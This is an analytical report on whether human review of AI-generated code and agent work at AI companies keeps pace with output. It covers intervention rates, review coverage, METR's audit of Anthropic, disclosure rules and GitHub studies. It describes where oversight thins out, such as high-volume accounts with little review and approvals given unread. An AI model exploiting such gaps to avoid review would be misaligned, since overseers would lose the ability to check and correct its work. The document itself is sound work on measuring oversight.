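The intervention rate is the share of agent tasks in which a person corrected, redirected or took over the work. It can fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks in spring and 100 in autumn, and intervene whenever they notice a serious mistake:

| | Tasks with a serious mistake | Noticed and corrected | Not noticed | Intervention rate |
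|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spring | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% |
| Autumn, if agents improved | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Autumn, if people became less attentive | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% |

The rate halves in both cases, but unnoticed mistakes fall from 10 to 5 if the agents improved and rise to 30 if people became less attentive.

OpenAI's rising success rate favours the explanation that agents improved, provided the classifier detects mistakes that the researcher missed. If it counts a task as successful because the researcher accepted the result and moved on, inattention would raise the success rate while lowering the intervention rate. This is a realistic concern, because TechRadar reports that agents' apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI could settle this by having experts re-examine a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened.

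Even an accurate intervention rate would not measure how much review the work receives, because a researcher who reads an agent's work carefully and finds nothing wrong intervenes no more than one who never opens it. Researchers may also intervene less because they have learned to write clearer instructions before the work starts, even if they think about the task just as much.

### What Google and Meta have disclosed

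Google's closest equivalent is a figure on human involvement in code changes. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish article on Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, reports that 11.9% of changes had very little human involvement in September 2026. Humans directed or contributed directly to the other 88% or so.

That 88% does not measure review coverage. An engineer who writes detailed instructions has been heavily involved in a change even if nobody reads the resulting code. If an agent writes a change almost by itself and two engineers then examine it closely, whether the change belongs in the 11.9% depends on whether Google counts checking as involvement.

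Google's chief executive said that engineers approved the company's AI-generated code. If he meant all of it, his remark is the closest any of these companies has come to a public claim about how much of its AI-generated work people review.

The available figures for Meta are targets for using AI. Jacobs reports that, according to internal documents, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the fourth quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the target for some teams was that 65% of engineers would use AI to write more than three-quarters of their committed code. Meeting these targets would create more work to review, but they don't cover how much review that work should receive.

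In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI and Google have released more detailed data on their internal use of AI than Anthropic has. He wants the data to judge what AI can do in real work, and success rates by task are more useful for that than a single index. For judging oversight, all three companies' figures have the same weakness.

A researcher might ask an agent, in one sentence, to repair a script that scores experiments, and the agent might succeed without help. She could read every line and repeat three old experiments before accepting the repair, or she could accept it as soon as she sees that the tests passed. Either way, the AI probably led the task on Anthropic's scale, and it succeeded unaided by OpenAI's measure. Google's figure would differ between the two cases only if checking counts as involvement.

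Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish the share of AI output that a person other than the author has reviewed, or any measure of how deep those reviews are. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, since He et al. used a mid-sized software company's ordinary pull-request records to calculate how its review coverage changed over more than two years.

### Why companies might not publish review data

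Companies would first need common definitions. If one company counted changes and another counted lines, their rates could differ widely even if their oversight were the same, like the 90% and 18% in the earlier example. Along with its rate, each company would have to publish the unit it counted, its definition of a reviewer and its rule for mixed human and AI work.

Companies have stronger commercial reasons to withhold some figures than others. Details of how AI speeds up training could help a competitor, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that people reviewed 70% of a company's AI-written changes. A breakdown by part of the codebase could create a security risk, because an attacker could use it to hide a malicious change where no human would review it. A company could avoid this risk by publishing the overall rate and showing the breakdown only to auditors.

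Employee privacy also limits how much detail companies can publish. Chan and colleagues suggest company-wide figures, which would protect individuals but could hide a critical team that reviews almost nothing.

Staff surveys have the same self-rating problem as AI graders. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. Both estimates could be true, because one person's faster coding doesn't speed up the whole company equally. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them.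 People asked how thoroughly they review AI work might answer just as casually, and they would also have a reason to overstate their thoroughness.

Publishing a review coverage figure can also make it a worse measure of oversight. If managers or regulators expected 95% coverage, a busy engineer could meet the target by clicking "approve" on changes she hadn't opened. Coverage would rise while oversight stayed the same, or fell if the clicking took time away from careful reviews. A company is less likely to mislead itself or others if it also reports how many planted errors its reviewers catch, because approving changes unread does not improve that number.

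### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An outsider with access to internal records can check some of what a company publishes. METR did this for Anthropic twice in 2026, but it was studying how much AI speeds up research, not how much people review.

In May, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated R&D and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Much of Anthropic's case rested on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but ordinary readers had only Anthropic's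 summaries.

The second investigation went much further. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, the material they received included test scores for unreleased models, computing data, internal surveys, documents on autonomous research contributions, and counts of code and pull requests. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

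METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

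METR acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

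Readers can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything, but METR could disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

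Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but it would be much weaker as a reason to withhold how many changes people reviewed.

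Even with the redactions, the investigation revealed that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration overall, which Anthropic's own publications had not shown. METR found this by comparing the public and private versions with other internal data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The same article reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free usage and access to models. That gives METR some independence, but it still needed Anthropic's invitation to see the data.

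METR did not assess how carefully people had checked the work behind the acceleration. That would have required review records as well as counts of pull requests. A company that can give outsiders test scores for unreleased models could presumably give them review records too.

### Confidential reports, averages and auditors

A company could report review data confidentially to a government agency. The agency could then see figures for individual teams and the riskiest code without the company revealing them to competitors or attackers. But the public would have to trust that the agency understood the data and would act on it. Zvi suggests compulsory disclosure for METR's findings, where Congress would obtain the full report and could subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows.

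An outside organisation could also collect figures from several companies and publish a combined result. METR (2025) planned something similar for the risk of losing control of AI systems, by assessing each company and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. An average may not keep each company's figure secret when few take part. If only two do, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. An average can also hide the worst company. If five companies review 90% of their AI-written changes and a sixth reviews 30%, the average is 80%. Publishing the lowest figure without the company's name would reveal the problem.

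Outside auditors could check a published figure and report the result without revealing the underlying records or code. Suppose a company reports that people independently reviewed 90% of its AI-written changes. An auditor draws 100 of those changes at random and finds a valid review of the final version for only 78. The true rate is probably between 69% and 85% (a 95% confidence interval), so the 90% claim is very unlikely to be right. To judge how thorough the reviews were, the auditor would also need time logs, planted errors or comprehension audits.

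The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list of changes. If the company supplies the list, it could leave out a whole platform or team, just as Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts. The auditor therefore needs direct access to the systems that store the work.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track key measurements. McCandlish described the plan as separate from METR's investigation. The measurements Anthropic has named include the automation index and the monitoring figures, so evaluators might check those without calculating review coverage.

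OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating the development of future AI systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules. A reporting law would make companies' figures appear more regularly and perhaps make them more comparable, but it could still leave out oversight. For example, success rates and spending on agents are signs of acceleration, but a company could publish both every month without revealing how much of the agents' work anyone had checked.

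### The duties now in force or due

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the law already provides a form of confidential reporting.

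Under the California law, a company can describe its safeguards and summarise the remaining risk without reporting what share of AI output people review, or how deeply. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore be penalised for falsely claiming in its framework that people check every change to its training code, but if it made no such claim, it would not have to show that those checks happen.

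In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

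Neither deadline requires companies to measure or publish human review. The standards could still require this, for example by making companies record who reviewed each change to training code and letting auditors test a random sample. Until the standards appear, the auditors that companies hire in December will have no common rule for how much human review is enough.

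## Is output growing faster than human review?

No leading AI company publishes how many hours its staff spend reviewing AI-generated work. Some publish how much their output has grown, which is enough to calculate how much review would have had to grow to keep up.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still spent the same number of hours on review, the time for each line fell to an eighth:

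**Review time per line = hours spent on review ÷ lines merged**

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and colleagues spent 50 minutes reviewing them, or 30 seconds per line. If the engineer later merges 800 lines a day and review time stays the same, each line gets less than 4 seconds. To keep spending 30 seconds per line, colleagues would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day for each engineer's code. Since engineers review one another's work, they would all spend most of their day on review.

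Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks even that was somewhat high. But reviewers have to read superfluous lines too, so the number of lines is a better guide to their workload than productivity is. If AI's extra lines are easier to read, the workload has grown less than eightfold.

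More review hours, safer code and help from AI could each make up part of the difference. The table adds them one at a time. It sets both the review needed and the review available in 2024 at 1:

| Assumption added | Review needed | Review available | Share of need met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight times as much code | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| People spend twice as many hours on review | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Half of the code is safe enough to merge without human review | 4 | 2 | 50% |
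| AI halves the time a person needs per line | 2 | 2 | 100% |

In this example, human review could therefore have kept up, but only with all three changes. Anthropic's later figure is more than 45 times as much code per engineer in the third quarter. At that level, the same three changes would meet only about 18% of the need for review.

Anthropic hasn't reported its review hours, so outsiders can't check the second row. On safety, many of its employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, a line of Claude's code needs roughly as much review as a line of human code did, unless it is in a low-risk part of the product.

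Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. However, the eightfold figure counts merged code, which had already passed whatever review the company required. If people had needed to read every line as carefully as in 2024, output could hardly have grown so much without a huge increase in review hours. Human review per line has therefore probably fallen at Anthropic, but measuring by how much would require the company's own records.

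### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

Infobae reports that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The 5.7 can't be compared directly with 3.1 because calendar days include weekends. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday.

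A researcher who spent two hours of each workday checking what agents did would have given each agent-hour about five minutes of checking in August, when 3.1 agent-workdays came to about 25 hours of running time. In October, when running time was about 64 hours, each agent-hour would have received less than two minutes.

Researchers also have to divide their attention between agents that run at the same time. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than 10% ran at least 16. Someone who divided an hour equally between 16 agents could give each less than four minutes.

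Running time is a rough measure of how much there is to review. One agent may watch a training run for eight hours and write two sentences about it, while another writes 1,000 lines of code in ten minutes. The amount of code and the number of experiments are closer measures of what a reviewer has to check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that code per active contributor at OpenAI has risen several-fold from pre-2025 levels, and that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Part of the rise in experiments may come from the company having more computing power.

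Human work on safety has grown too. OpenAI documented 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because it hired people and partly because existing researchers moved to this work. But these workweeks cover safety research in general, so they don't show whether people spent more time checking agents' output.

Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. If reviewing takes a fifth as long as writing, a colleague would need more than 4.8 hours to review the work from one of those days.

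Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. This caveat matters less for review, since someone has to check the code even if no one would have written it by hand.

### A study of 224 organisations

Public code allows a more direct comparison of output and review. Bodkin and colleagues studied the GitHub repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. For 179, mainly AI developers, they included every public repository they could access, 1,278 in total. For the other 45, which include large companies with much unrelated software, they included only repositories on AI topics, 857 in total.

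They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. To treat old and new pull requests alike, they counted only reviews, comments and merges that happened within eight weeks of each one's creation. In the two quarters they checked, more than 97% of reviews, comments and merges happened within that time.

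Three kinds of trace counted as evidence of AI use: labels that coding tools add to commits, accounts that belong to coding agents, and branch names with prefixes such as "codex/". No pull request from early 2024 had any of these traces, so that period serves as the baseline. Some engineers already used chatbots and code completion then, but those tools leave no such traces.

By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had a trace of AI. The true share is probably much higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some merge methods erase it. Some people name their own branches "claude/" or "cursor/", which can create false matches, but leaving out the doubtful cases lowers the AI share by only 0.11 percentage points.

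Bodkin and colleagues put the 42 accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter of the study in a separate group, which they call "fleet operators". The definition depends only on volume, so the group may include work by people and conventional automation as well as by AI.

### Coverage fell mainly for high-volume accounts

Human review of changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. Coverage of AI changes was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Combining the study's monthly figures gives these quarterly rates:

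| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 78% |
| Detected AI use | none found | 70% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 22% |
| All of these | 76% | 69% |

The gap in review rates between AI changes and other changes nearly disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors. In June 2026, for example, the unweighted rates were 71.2% for AI changes and 78.8% for other changes, while the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. The unweighted rate counts every change equally, so a few repositories that merge many AI changes with little review can lower it. The gap therefore seems to come from such repositories rather than from a general habit of accepting AI's work without review.

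Almost all of the fall in total coverage came from high-volume accounts. Without them, coverage fell only from 77.4% to 76.9%. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell by more than half.

Even this fall depends on which repositories one includes. Bodkin and colleagues also examined a panel of 332 repositories that were active in every quarter. In that panel, the median review rate for high-volume accounts was about 40% in the later period, and the monthly figures for the second quarter of 2026 combine to about 46%, close to the 49% of early 2024. Most of the decline in the full population therefore came from repositories outside the panel, where high-volume accounts made three-quarters of their changes.

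### Comments per line fell much further

In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 inline comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for AI changes (36% of the baseline) and 1.82 for other changes (46%). New repositories don't explain the fall, because rates in the constant panel fell almost as much, to 36% and 52% of that panel's baseline.

The timing is less clear, since the study has no data between March 2024 and October 2025. By October 2025, the rate for changes without detected AI use had already fallen to 72% of the baseline, even though only about 3% of pull requests that quarter showed traces of AI use. Either many engineers were using AI without leaving traces, or part of the decline has another cause.

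Although comments per line fell, a rough estimate suggests that each contributor's code received at least as many comments as before. Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors and found that the median amount of code they submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 to 17,700 lines a quarter. Multiplying that growth by the change in comments per line gives 2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02 times as many comments for AI changes and 2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30 times as many for the rest.

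But combining a median with a pooled rate doesn't give an exact total. Suppose three contributors each wrote 1,000 lines in 2024, and now two write 3,000 and one writes 30,000. The median has tripled, but the total has grown twelvefold. If comments per line fell to a third, multiplying that by the median's growth would imply that total comments held steady, when they had quadrupled. The study's median also covers code that regular contributors submitted, while its comment rates cover merged and reviewed code from everyone.

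The monthly figures allow a better estimate. Reviewers wrote about 54,000 comments in early 2024 and 108,000 in the second quarter of 2026, excluding high-volume accounts. The number of comments doubled, while the number of reviewed lines grew 4.4-fold. More repositories were active by then, so each reviewer didn't necessarily write twice as much.

| Average per reviewed change | Early 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
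|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines | 366 | 626 | +71% |
| Human inline comments | 1.45 | 1.14 | −22% |

Comments per line fell mostly because changes got larger. If the average change had stayed at 366 lines, the rate would have fallen by about a fifth instead of more than half. A reviewer who writes one comment on a 626-line change may have neglected much of it, or may have sensibly skipped several hundred lines of machine-generated files. The study counts those lines like any others.

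### Are reviewers really paying less attention?

Undetected AI use makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. Regular contributors with no trace of AI use still submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, so some of them were probably using it. The comparison is therefore between changes labelled as AI and unlabelled changes that probably include some AI work. The decline since 2024 is a more reliable finding, because it appears in both groups and doesn't depend on the labels.

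AI reviewers may also be making the minor comments that people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues exclude comments from known AI reviewers. If an AI points out every misspelled name and missing test, people have less to comment on, even if they read just as closely. At the software company He et al. studied, the share of changes with human comments fell while AI review spread, a pattern that fits this explanation and declining attention equally well. A company could distinguish the two by counting only human comments on design and logic, before and after it introduced an AI reviewer.

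The results may not carry over to private companies. Maintainers of public projects often review strangers' work and have to put their objections in writing, while colleagues can settle a problem in conversation. Some contributors to public projects also have reasons to hide their use of AI. Coverage fell substantially at He et al.'s company, but over roughly the same period it hardly changed for most contributors to public AI projects.

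### Other measurements over time

The broadest data from private companies is in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers about 22,000 developers over two years. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---:|
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
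| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Median wait for the first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |

Comments rose more slowly than pull request size, so comments per line fell by about 17% (1.25 ÷ 1.51 = 0.83). Faros counts human and AI comments together, and AI reviewed none of the pull requests in its previous dataset but a quarter of those in this one. If AI's share of the comments grew as a result, human comments per line fell even further.

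The 31% increase in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret without the starting level. If it refers to the share of merges that went unreviewed, it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 52%. If it refers to the number, part of the rise comes from developers merging 16% more pull requests overall, and the share would have risen by about 13%.

Faros reports a fivefold rise in "review time", but that measure includes time when nobody was looking at the work, so the rise is evidence of longer queues rather than closer reading.

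Changes have also grown larger outside Faros' customer base. The median pull request in DX's data grew by 64% in a year. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that agents' changes became moderately larger over the course of projects, while the time to merge them stayed about the same.

In Yu and colleagues' study of 400 repeat reviewers, by contrast, the size of agents' changes stayed flat, so size can't explain why comments per review fell by 22%. The comments also became shorter, and reviewers went from writing 18.6 words per review to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rates were stable wrote about as many as before.

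Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. This trend seems to go against Yu and colleagues' results, a conflict that Agarwal and colleagues point out. But Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did when they looked. A project that used to merge half of its agents' changes without review could start to review nearly all of them, but with shorter reviews.

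Agarwal and colleagues also warn that choosing a different but equally defensible method can reverse the direction of a result. A company tracking its own trend should therefore set its definitions in advance and recalculate old figures whenever it changes a definition.

### Three different claims

The statement that people can't keep up with AI's output can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

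| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Human review per line is falling | Review time or comments per line, measured the same way over time | Comments per line have fallen; nobody has published active review time |
| Oversight achieved is falling | The total amount of review and how well it works, at two or more dates | Total comments have risen in public AI projects; their quality is unknown |
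| The oversight gap is widening | Oversight achieved and the amount the work needs, at two or more dates | Output has grown quickly; the need per line is unknown |

**Human review per line** has very probably fallen. Comments per line fell in public AI projects and, by the calculation above, at Faros' customers. Review time per line has likely fallen at Anthropic too, given its growth in output. Companies would have to publish active review time to confirm the decline, because comments per line can fall for other reasons.

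**Oversight achieved** may well have risen. Even with high-volume accounts included, people reviewed about 100,000 merged changes in the public AI projects in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 38,000 in early 2024. But oversight also requires understanding, so it could have fallen if reviewers now understand much less of what they approve. Repeated comprehension audits or tests with planted errors could show whether this has happened, but nobody has published such results for two dates.

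The oversight gap can widen even as the amount of oversight rises. Suppose the work in early 2024 needed 100 units of oversight and got 80, a gap of 20. If the amount of code then grew 4.4-fold and human review doubled, as comments did in the public projects, the work would need 440 units and get 160, a gap of 280. The gap would stay at 20 only if each line needed about 41% as much oversight as before (180 ÷ 440).

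The need for review per line may have fallen that far in some projects, such as those where most of the additional code consists of simple tests or where agents have become much more reliable. The studies of defects disagree too much to settle this. At Anthropic, where output grew eightfold, the need per line would have to fall to about 23% of its earlier level if human review had doubled (180 ÷ 800). That seems unlikely if Claude's code was only about as good as human code, and decisions about how to train more capable models may also carry higher stakes than before. The gap at Anthropic has therefore probably widened, but this is an inference from volume and from employees' opinions of the code.

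A company could test the third claim by having experts re-review a random sample of merged changes every year. Suppose the samples suggested that 2% of 10,000 merged changes had serious faults one year and 1% of 40,000 did the next. The rate would have halved, but the number of changes with serious faults that got past review would have doubled from 200 to 400. If the company published only the rate, review would appear to be catching up with output.
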